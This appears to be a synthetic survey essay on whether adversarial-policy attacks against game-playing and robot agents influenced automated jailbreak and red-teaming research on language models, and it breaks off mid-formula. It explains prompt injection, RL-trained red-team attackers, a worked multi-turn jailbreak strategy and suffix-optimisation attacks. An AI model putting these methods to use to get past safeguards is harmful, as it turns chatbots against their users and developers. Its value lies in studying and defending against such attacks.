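# Adversarial policies against reinforcement learning agents and their influence on language-model jailbreak research

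## The two bodies of research and what would count as influence

An adversarial attack tries to make a trained machine learning model fail by giving it an input or an opponent chosen for that purpose. From 2017, researchers attacked agents that had learned to play games or control simulated robots. From 2022, researchers also built programs to attack language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two efforts look alike because in both, the attacker keeps the trained model fixed and searches for something that defeats it. This could mean that the later researchers learned from the earlier ones, or that similar problems led different people to similar solutions.

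### Agents, language models and the attacks on them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its total reward rises. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function.

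The idea of attacking such networks came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network f labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they minimised ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r staying in its permitted range. The changes were nearly invisible, yet the network labelled several of the altered pictures "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such pictures adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, which a network labels as another animal.

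Two further findings from 2013 recur in everything that follows. The first is transfer, the success of an attack found on one model against another. In one test on handwritten digits, a smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the images built to fool another network, while larger random noise caused no errors. The second is adversarial training, or training a model on attacks found against it. Szegedy and colleagues had early success with this on digits, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster way to produce the examples.

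In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the method to agents. They altered the pixels of Atari games before the policy saw them, an attack called an observation perturbation, and caused a Pong player to miss the ball. They suggested that an attacker might also paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car's lane-following. They tested white-box attackers, who can see the victim's network, and black-box attackers, who cannot. This access is part of a threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, controls and wants, and of what counts as success.

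An adversarial policy is trained to make a particular victim fail by acting in the environment they share. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) bases its threat model on the fact that most attackers cannot directly edit what the victim observes. A pedestrian or another driver, for example, can only move in front of a car's camera, not edit what it records. The paper's second example comes from finance, where a trader can place misleading orders but cannot rewrite anyone else's. Its adversarial policies beat simulated humanoid robots, often by lying on the ground. Those in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, without playing Go well.

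A language model produces text, and its developers usually train it further to refuse some requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes the model against a reward model learned from human judgements. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Fortune (2023) described the small community that collects jailbreaks and gave the example of a user who wants a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. Users began jailbreaking without a research programme. People got past ChatGPT's safeguards by the end of its first day, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, and a report in the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022) also puts the time at less than a day.

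In prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker is a third party. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model then acts against its own user. *PISmith* (2026) mentions an attacker who wants a phishing link to appear in the model's answer.

Automated red teaming uses a program to do the attacker's work, so that developers can find failures before users do. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist messages to more than 50,000 followers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model, the red-team model, write questions, a second answer them, and a classifier pick out the harmful answers. Other researchers focused on jailbreaks. Digital Trends (2024) reported on an automated process called Masterkey, whose makers claimed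 three times the success of ordinary prompts, though a press report of a team's own claim is weak evidence for the figure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples for images (later papers usually cite the work as 2014) |
| February 2017 | Huang and colleagues attack game-playing agents through their observations |
| 2019 | Gleave and colleagues train adversarial policies |
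| February 2022 | Perez and colleagues use language models to red-team a language model |
| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues beat KataGo |
| From the end of November 2022 | Users jailbreak ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Researchers automate the search for jailbreaks |
| 2025 and 2026 | Researchers train attackers by reinforcement learning against language models and the agents built on them, including *PISmith* |

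The Go attack, the best-known result on adversarial policies, appeared nine months after the paper by Perez and colleagues, so its publication cannot have prompted the first automated red teaming of this kind. Work from 2017 to 2019 could have prompted it. After 2022, research on language models could also have influenced research on game-playing agents.

### How adversaries entered AI safety research

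Early AI safety research agendas were mostly about accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, and proposed five research problems: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. None of them involves an outside attacker, and "security" has one line in a list of related topics near the end of the paper.

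Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples under reward hacking, where an agent earns high reward in a way its designer did not intend. They pointed out that if the reward comes from a neural network, the agent may find inputs on which that network gives absurdly high scores. They suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy. In this case, the agent under training exploits the weakness, and there is no outside attacker.

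A footnote in the same paper separates security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate system, from abuse, where an adversary uses a system to attack others. Jailbreaks fit awkwardly into this division and had no obvious place on the agenda in 2016. A user who talks a chatbot out of its refusals is attacking the system, and may be doing so to use it against someone else.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) listed robustness to adversaries as a separate problem. The paper presents a set of small test environments from DeepMind, the AI laboratory. A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which an agent moves one step at a time. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers really want. The paper calls a task a specification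 problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if they are the same and something else makes the task hard. It classes robustness to adversaries as a robustness problem.

In the "friend or foe" environment, the agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. A friend places the reward in the green room, a foe places it in the red room, and it is placed at random in the white room. The friend and foe both predict the agent's next choice from its past choices. The friend puts the reward in the box the agent seems likely to open, and the foe puts it in the other.

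The agent needs opposite strategies in the two rooms. Suppose it opens the left box with a fixed probability p, and the friend or foe has learned p. In the friend's room, the agent finds the reward with probability max(p, 1 − p), which reaches 1 if it always opens the same box. In the foe's room, the probability is min(p, 1 − p), which is 0 if it always opens the same box and peaks at one half when it chooses between the boxes with even odds.

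Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, separately in each room. Both did well with the friend. Against the foe, A2C settled on a randomised policy and came close to the best possible result. Rainbow came to rely on the random moves it occasionally made during training to explore, walking into a wall until one of them carried it left or right. This worked tolerably until the training schedule had cut the share of random moves to 1%, which left the policy almost deterministic, and it then did poorly.

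The foe in the friend-or-foe task of "AI Safety Gridworlds" resembles an adversarial policy more than it resembles altered pixels, because it adapts to one victim and acts only through the environment. However, it is a short, hand-written rule with no training, and it was designed to test whether an agent could recognise hostile intent, whereas later attackers looked for unknown weaknesses. "AI Safety Gridworlds" cites research on bandit problems with adversarial payoffs, the 2013 and 2014 papers on adversarial images, and the attack on Atari agents that Huang and colleagues had published nine months earlier. At least some safety researchers at DeepMind therefore knew of attacks on agents by November 2017.

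Later researchers built on the environment. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) recast the red room as a game between an attacker who chooses a target and a defender who must guess it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models without stating the goals or the rewards. In "friend or foe", the best model averaged about 38 points out of a maximum near 40, and the weakest about 22. This is a documented link between the gridworlds and language models, but the 2026 paper addressed a different question. It used the gridworlds as a controlled setting for studying reward hacking, and the foe's room was one of its easier tasks.

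### Four possible histories

Direct influence would mean that people who built attacks on language models had read the work on agents and taken a method, a threat model or a result from it. Such borrowing tends to leave specific evidence. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* is a good example from within reinforcement learning. It names the gridworld paper, reproduces its room, repeats the finding that a standard algorithm fails there, and then reduces the problem to a single state with two actions. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a reused environment or piece of code, an author's statement about where the idea came from, or a citation at the point where a paper explains a design choice. Copied details that could easily have been different would also be strong evidence.

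Influence can also pass through shared people or tools rather than texts. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2013 paper on images, the 2014 paper on faster attacks and the 2017 paper on Atari agents, so in that case a method can be traced through a person. Shared tools are harder to interpret. Perez and colleagues trained one version of their red-team model with A2C, the algorithm that had handled the foe's room so well, and most of them worked at DeepMind. But A2C was in general use, and neither fact shows that anything about adversaries passed between the two projects. Overlapping names and software show only that influence was possible. Showing that it occurred takes further evidence, such as testimony or an unusual technique that appears in both bodies of work.

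Under common descent, both fields would draw on image adversarial examples without drawing on each other. Both would then be expected to cite the image research, and Gleave and colleagues and Perez and colleagues do relate their work to the 2013 paper. Transfer between models, adversarial training and the search for a fixed model's errors were all present in that research, so sharing them is weak evidence that one field influenced the other. Training the attacker as a policy, by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim, is more telling because the image research lacked it. This method appears in the 2019 agent work and again in the 2022 red teaming, and common descent does not explain it.

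Language-model researchers could still have discovered trained attackers independently. Someone with a language model to test, a classifier that scores its answers, and an algorithm that raises scores may well arrive at a trained attacker unaided. We would then expect motives from inside the field, separate vocabulary, and design choices that follow from local needs. Perez and colleagues do give their own reasons, chiefly the Tay episode and the cost of paying people to write test questions. The first ChatGPT jailbreaks are an even clearer case of independent discovery, since users can experiment with a chatbot without reading any research.

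Shared formalism is weak evidence of influence. *Learning to Inject* (2026) models prompt injection as a Markov decision process, in which an attacker model writes a text piece by piece and receives its reward at the end. This resembles the mathematics of adversarial policies, but the paper cites a 1990 work by Puterman for it, published long before either field existed. Shared words such as "policy" and "victim" are also weak evidence, because anyone trained in reinforcement learning or computer security would use them anyway.

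The four histories can also be true at the same time. A paper might take its optimiser from a shared toolkit and its notion of an attack from image research, but develop its threat model independently.

A jailbreak paper's failure to cite adversarial policies is, on its own, weak evidence against influence. Authors leave out work that influenced them for many ordinary reasons, such as short page limits, ideas picked up in conversation, and methods so familiar that nobody credits them. Blog posts and commercial products often have no reference list to search. How much a missing reference counts depends on how much more often it occurs without influence than with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that influenced authors omit the reference 40% of the time and uninfluenced authors 95% of the time. Someone who had put the probability of influence at 50% would then lower it to about 30%, which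 is a real change but far from a refutation. A missing reference counts for more in a paper that surveys neighbouring work at length, and for more still when many such papers by different groups omit it. A reference that does appear may show only that the authors knew of the work by the time they published, because the survey of related work is often written after the experiments are finished.

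## Experiments that attacked reinforcement learning agents

By early 2022, language-model researchers could have read about attackers who altered what an agent saw, chose its starting situation, or trained an opponent to beat it. The attack on KataGo followed later that year.

### Altered observations

Attacks on image classifiers might not have carried over to agents, because an agent gathers its own training data as it plays instead of learning from a fixed set of pictures. Two agents that learn the same game can encounter different situations and end up with quite different networks, so an adversarial example that fools one might not affect the other. Huang and colleagues therefore trained many policies. They applied three learning algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) to each of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and ran every combination five times from different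 random starting weights. They attacked only the policies that played well, at most three per combination.

For the attack itself they used the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Let x be the picture that the policy receives, θ the weights of its network, y its output, and J(θ, x, y) a loss that rises as the policy moves away from the action it currently prefers. The attacker adds to the picture

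η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's top-ranked action less likely, and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. The attacker does not need to know the best move, because the method assumes that a well-trained policy already ranks it highest.

In many cases, changing each pixel's brightness by an ε of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, and Huang and colleagues noted that the altered and original pictures look identical once converted to that format. An attacker would therefore have to insert the change inside the agent's software, between the camera and the network. The researchers also tried concentrating the same total change on a few pixels, which did the most damage. In Pong, the best such change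 added a false ball below the real one.

Agents trained with each of the three algorithms were vulnerable, and those trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. For the black-box attacks, Huang and colleagues computed the changes on one policy and applied them to another. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the network's design but not its weights, and weaker still when the attacker did not know the algorithm either. Even then, it lowered scores considerably in most games, so the agents' different training experiences had not protected them from transferred attacks.

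Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used the same gradient method on a Pong agent and examined when an attacker needs to act. Random noise did serious damage only at a strength of about 0.05, while the gradient method succeeded at 0.001. They then altered frames only when the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, was high. In Pong, this means the agent is close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective. Altering every tenth frame changed about 125 frames but was much less effective. The attacker could also compute a change once every ten frames and reuse it in between without making the attack less effective.

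Kos and Song reported that they had worked independently of Huang and colleagues and had submitted to the same workshop. Both teams included researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In the same year, each team adapted the existing image attack to agents that played from images, using the same game and the same formula. Their work was similar because both drew on that earlier attack.

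Later work suggested that the weakness comes partly from the games, not only from individual networks. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a damaging change from a single moment of one Atari game and applied it to every frame of another. In several cases this lowered the score in the second game, while a random change of the same size had little effect.

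These papers gave later language-model researchers little beyond what was already in the image research. The new element was time, because an agent makes a long series of decisions. Kos and Song found that an attacker can wait to act until the few decisions that matter.

### Searching for rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied how often an agent fails when nobody tampers with its input, whereas a gradient attack measures how badly it fails under tampering. Their adversary could choose only the starting situation, such as the shape of a race track or the posture of a simulated humanoid. It had to choose from situations that the environment could produce and that fell within the range on which the agent had trained.

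Serious failures are rare, which makes them hard to find by random testing. A tester who picks situations at random needs at least 1/ε trials to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below ε. Uesato and colleagues imagined a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive about 100 million miles to find out whether its car was worth selling. After slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random trials would still have about a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls, and testers usually run far fewer.

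To find an agent's rare failures, Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting situation x. The tester draws a batch of possible situations, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Training the predictor requires examples of failure. The finished agent rarely fails, so they took these examples from earlier versions of it, which had failed far more often.

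They used a simplified case to explain why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g measures how hard the situation is and h how weak the agent is. If an early version of the agent fails r times as often as the final one, it provides r times as many failures for learning g. A poor estimate of h for the final agent does no harm, because h is the same for every situation and does not affect which one looks most dangerous. The method depends on the early and late versions failing in related ways. If training removes the old weaknesses and creates new ones, the predictor will select the wrong situations.

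In the two simulations, the assumption held well enough. The median search for a failure took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in the driving game and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid, where it needed 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The humanoid search time fell from 77 hours to 0.1 hours, or to a little over one hour including the time spent training the predictor. A method that needed less computation, rerunning the agent on every situation in which it had failed during training, often worked too. But for one of the five humanoids, this method found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those situations while still failing in others.

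Uesato and colleagues designed their method for testers, who need to estimate an agent's overall risk as well as find failures. An attacker needs only one failure that works, however rarely it would occur by chance. To estimate the risk, they sampled dangerous situations more often than they would naturally occur, then gave each observed failure a correspondingly smaller weight, which keeps the estimate right on average even when the predictor is poor. This reduced the number of humanoid trials needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the truth from 510,000 to 15,000. Testers also have the complete record of the agent's training, which outside attackers normally lack.

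Automated red teaming of language models has the same purpose. Uesato and colleagues described their predictor as the value function of an adversary that receives a reward of 1 for each failure. But this adversary makes one choice at the start and takes no further action, so they did not train an attacker that acts throughout. They also pointed out that a simulator can automatically determine whether a robot has fallen, whereas a person has to judge whether a freely altered image should still count as a bird. Language has the same problem, which is why Perez and colleagues needed a classifier.

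### Adversarial policies against simulated robots

Few outsiders can choose an agent's starting situation, and even fewer can edit its input. Speaking to MIT Technology Review about attacks that add a little noise to the input, Adam Gleave said he was "a bit skeptical of them being a threat". In the 2019 paper by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker could only control a body in the same simulated world as the victim.

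Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, and then released. These victims had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's network fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights or activations. Its only reward came at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Because the victim never changed, the researchers could treat it as part of the environment and train the adversary with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

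In "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of episodes against the victim, which played the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched. In "Kick and Defend", a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper did not stand up either. The lecture slides *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Gleave, 2023) give its win rate as 93%, against 80% for a normal goalkeeper.

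Gleave and colleagues tested whether the adversary won through what the victim saw or through physical interference. They built a masked victim, identical to the original except that it always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. Masking hurt the victim against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the masked victim won 99% of its games against the adversary, while the original had lost 86%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the adversary won through what the victim saw, because only the victim's observation of its opponent changed.

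The victim might also have failed just because it had never met such strange behavior. To test this, Gleave and colleagues used two more opponents, one that moved at random and one that stayed still. These won less than 1% of the time in "You Shall Not Pass" and the sumo games, so lying on the ground was not enough to win. The adversary had found particular positions that disrupted the runner in "You Shall Not Pass". The result was less clear in "Kick and Defend", where the random and motionless goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of episodes. Some of the adversary's success there may have come from the kicker often missing on its own.

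The attack was weaker in "Sumo Humans", where a wrestler loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a wrestler who fell before any contact lost, whereas the original game ended in a draw. The victims had trained under the original rule and may have had less reason to learn to stay upright when nobody was touching them, so the 88% probably overstates the adversary's skill.

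"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" used two sumo games to study dimensionality, meaning how many of the numbers the victim observes can be influenced by the attacker. Research on images had suggested that more dimensions make a model easier to attack. The opponent's joints are described by 24 numbers in "Sumo Humans" and by 15 in "Sumo Ants", which has four-legged robots. The adversary did much worse in Sumo Ants, as the hypothesis predicts. However, a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple than a two-legged one, and a comparison of two bodies cannot separate that effect from the effect of dimensionality.

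Finally, the researchers examined the victims' activations, the values inside a network as it processes an observation. They fitted a statistical model to the activations that a normal opponent produced and used it to score how typical the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the least typical activations. The random opponent's were nearly as atypical, yet it hardly ever won outside "Kick and Defend". A network can be in an unfamiliar state and still choose good actions, so unusual activations do not explain the attack.

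The 2019 paper was the most useful of this early work for people building attacks on language models, because it contained a complete procedure for training an attacker. It also showed that the attacker can succeed without being good at the task, so a weak system may be able to find flaws in a much stronger one.

### The attack on KataGo

Gleave's slides give two possible explanations for the results, that adversarial attacks are strong or that the victim policy is stupid. The experiments with simulated robots could not show which was right. The slides also give two hypotheses that led to the work on Go. Adversarial examples might disappear once a system is far better than any human, or they might be errors of snap judgement that a system could correct by thinking ahead.

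KataGo was suited to testing both. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search procedure then explores possible continuations. Researchers can raise the number of "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo explores before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human player.

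Wang and colleagues' attacker had more access than the one in the robot experiments. It could run KataGo's network on any position, though it had no access to the weights, and its own search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights, so at first it would have lost every game against the full program and learned little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Uesato and colleagues had similarly used earlier, weaker versions of an agent to obtain failures, because the finished agent produced almost none.

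The first successful adversary beat KataGo by exploiting the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead on points. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reports a win rate above 99% against KataGo without search, and above 50% when KataGo used enough search to be near-superhuman. Some readers objected that KataGo was only behaving like a polite human, who would pass in the same position and agree with the opponent which stones were dead. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off the features that imitate human etiquette and used rules on which KataGo had trained. In one sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo lost 247 of the games.

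Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary. It won by a different method, which involved no dispute about scoring. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. This second adversary achieved the 97% win rate. Wang and colleagues tested it against KataGo at several levels of search and against two other superhuman Go programs that it had never played.

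| Opponent | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games against it at 10 million visits, a setting at which a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware. The test had only 50 games, which leaves a wide margin of error. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find the move that would have avoided defeat, but it chose a losing move in all five.

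Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. To show that they had not simply found an efficient way to train a strong Go player, Wang and colleagues required the adversary to be weak against other opponents. It lost to a novice on the team, and when the public played it on the Go server KGS, it settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

The adversary won much less often against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo than against KataGo. Its wins are still remarkable for so weak a player, since even the best humans almost never beat these programs. It was also at a disadvantage because it planned its moves by predicting its opponent's replies as if it were still facing KataGo. Human players did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring without a computer's help. He won 14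 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, and won again after giving it nine free stones at the start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other players repeated the attack against four more programs or versions, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The programs therefore shared the weakness, even though the trained adversary had fitted its play closely to KataGo.

KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these faults before. A trained attacking program found the strategy, and people then learned it from the program. With chatbots, users found jailbreaks by hand, and researchers automated the search afterwards. Jailbreak researchers therefore had working attacks to start from and did not need a result from Go to know that attacks existed.

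### Lessons the authors drew, and their references to language models

The early papers, from 2017 and 2018, discussed what their results meant for machines that move or trade. Huang and colleagues, and Kos and Song, had self-driving cars in mind. Uesato and colleagues wrote about cars and robots, and hoped that simulated environments would shift research on adversarial examples away from tiny changes to images. None of them proposed attacking a language model.

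Gleave and colleagues did not mention language models either. They advised caution about self-play because it had left serious faults in policies that seemed strong. They also recommended using adversarial policies to uncover failures even where no attacker is expected, a purpose close to that of Uesato and colleagues. Their closest reference to language was a citation of a 2017 paper on negotiation dialogues, in a list of possible uses of reinforcement learning. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) again named negotiation, along with driving and automated trading, and noted that a trading failure had cost Knight Capital 460 million dollars.

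Language models appear only in passing in the Go research. In the 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues observed that language models were still worse than people at many tasks, which made KataGo the harder test of whether ability brings robustness. They also cited work on language models that search through alternatives or criticise their own answers, as examples of techniques that might improve robustness. In their conclusion, they warned about automated trading and autonomous vehicles but did not mention chatbots. They also suggested that an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. This idea applies to language models as well as to Go, but it was already familiar from image research.

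The team was more direct in its talks and posts. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) lists natural language processing systems among those that adversarial inputs can defeat, and gives the example of adding a distracting sentence to a paragraph. Gleave also told Scientific American that the results could have broad implications for AI, including the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team made all these remarks after ChatGPT's release.

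Gleave's slides from April 2023 list image, audio and language models as systems already known to have adversarial examples, then put a question mark after game-playing programs stronger than any human. The weakness of language models was thus a premise of the Go research, which tested whether Go programs shared it.

The slides draw a lesson for language models and other AI systems that concerns training more than jailbreaks. Many plans for making AI safe, including RLHF, optimise one system against the judgement of another. Faults like KataGo's in the judging system would create the danger that Amodei and colleagues had described as reward hacking. Gleave thought that removing such faults would be valuable but was probably intractable, since researchers had spent a decade on the special case of small changes to images and made limited progress. He preferred to look for training methods that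 would remain safe even if the judging system could be fooled. *Beyond the Board*, a later study of defences in Go, found new attacks against each defence it tested.

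## Threat models compared formally

The attack on simulated robots and the automated red teaming of language models are partly the same mathematical problem. Writing both in the same notation shows which parts a language-model researcher could have taken unchanged from the earlier work and which had to come from elsewhere.

### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues start from a Markov game, a framework published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953 that resembles a Markov decision process but has two players. At each step, the game is in some state s, the attacker chooses an action a, and the victim chooses an action v. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a, v) gives the probability of each next state s′. Each player then receives a reward, and the attacker's is R(s, a, v, s′). Each player's best policy depends on the other player's policy.

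Now suppose the victim stops learning. Its policy π(v | s) assigns fixed probabilities to its actions in each state. To the attacker, the victim's choice is then just another source of chance, like a roll of the dice, and the attacker can average over it:

T*(s′ | s, a) = Σᵥ π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v).

The new rule T* depends only on the state and the attacker's action. The attacker's reward also absorbs the victim, because v is now a random draw from π. What remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with one player. The attacker looks for a policy σ(a | s) that makes the expected value of

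R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

as large as possible. Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Black-box access is enough, because the attacker can play against the victim, observe the results, and use reinforcement learning to find a good policy from these trials. The attacker cannot calculate such a policy directly, since even someone who knows the simulator's physics exactly does not know π, and so does not know T*.

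The reduction requires the victim to stay fixed. Gleave and colleagues considered this realistic because engineers usually validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. The state must also include everything that affects the victim's choice. Several of the robots had networks with a memory of earlier steps, and that memory belongs in the state. Because the attacker could not see it, the attacker's problem was, strictly speaking, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the player sees only part of the state.

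### The red-teaming objective

For the red teaming of Perez and colleagues, let x be the red-team model's prompt, y the target model's answer, and r(x, y) the classifier's harm score for the pair. Training by reinforcement learning aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from σ(x) and y drawn from π(y | x).

Red-teaming a language model with another model fits the same construction. The prompt is the attacker's action, the answer is the victim's action, the red-team model is the policy σ, and the frozen target is π. The episode has one starting state and ends after one step, so the attacker has no later rewards to discount or future states to plan for. The robots act simultaneously, whereas a language model reads the prompt before it answers, but counting the prompt as part of the state that the victim observes removes this difference.

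"One step" here means one exchange. The red-team model writes its prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a learning algorithm can treat each token as a separate action, but the victim responds only after the prompt is complete.

Perez and colleagues did not assume access to the internals of the target or the classifier. The score r could come from a trained network or from a few lines of code that look for a social security number. In their main experiment, they rewarded the red-team model with −log(1 − r), where r was the classifier's probability that the answer was offensive. With natural logarithms, this reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so it strongly favours prompts whose answers the classifier rates as almost certainly offensive.

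Perez and colleagues also added a term that has no counterpart in the robot attack. Maximising expected harm alone can lead the red-team model to write one successful prompt over and over, so they penalised it for moving too far from the language model it started as, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. A developer who wants to repair a chatbot needs many different failures, whereas Gleave and colleagues needed only one reliable routine to show that the victim could lose.

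Multi-turn dialogue makes the attack sequential again. The red-team model writes message xᵢ after reading all the earlier messages and answers, so the state is the conversation so far. Perez and colleagues described this as a generalisation of their single-turn method, but they produced the dialogues by prompting the red-team model and used reinforcement learning only for single questions. Unlike the robot adversaries of 2019, therefore, none of their attackers learned to act over many turns.

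In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) describe jailbreaking as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the target model is the environment and its parameters are part of the hidden state. At each step, the attacker picks one of five ways to rewrite a prompt, and a helper model does the rewriting. They concluded that the reward function and episode length mattered most to the attacker's success. The attacker performed worse when given five more kinds of rewriting, perhaps because it had more to explore on the same training budget.

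This shared formalism is weak evidence of borrowing, because the reduction works for any system that stays fixed while someone probes it.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker with three moves, A, B and C, faces a victim whose policy is fixed. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the victim fails and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward for a move equals the chance that the victim fails.

| Attacker's move | Expected reward at the start | Expected reward straight after C |
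|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

In the game, the attacker is a blocker and the victim is a runner, which fails by falling over and loses 1 when it does. Move A is a dive, B is a charge, and C is an odd posture that never topples the runner but leaves it badly placed to avoid a dive. In a one-step episode, the blocker should charge, for an expected reward of 0.3. If the episode instead lasts two steps and ends early if the runner falls, charging twice earns an expected 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Taking up the posture and then diving earns 0.6, the most of any of the nine possible plans. The posture is therefore the best first move, but a blocker that considered only its immediate reward would never choose it, because it earns nothing by itself.

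In the conversation, the victim is a chatbot. Moves A and B are two ways of making a forbidden request, C is a harmless message that changes the context, and the attacker earns 1 when a judge scores the answer as harmful. The arithmetic is identical, so an attacker who can send only one message should choose B, and one who can send two should choose C and then A.

The two settings differ in where the rewards come from. A simulator can detect a fall, but in the conversation a judge has to assign each reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the judge is right about B, but only a third of the answers it flags after C and A are really harmful. The attacker will still learn to play C and then A, because that plan's average reward is 0.6. Its real success rate will be 0.2, below the 0.51 it could get by playing B twice.

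### Suffix optimisation as an image attack on text

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated jailbreaks in a different way. They kept the user's request x as it was and searched for a string of tokens z to place after it. The search minimises

L(z) = −log π(y* | x, z),

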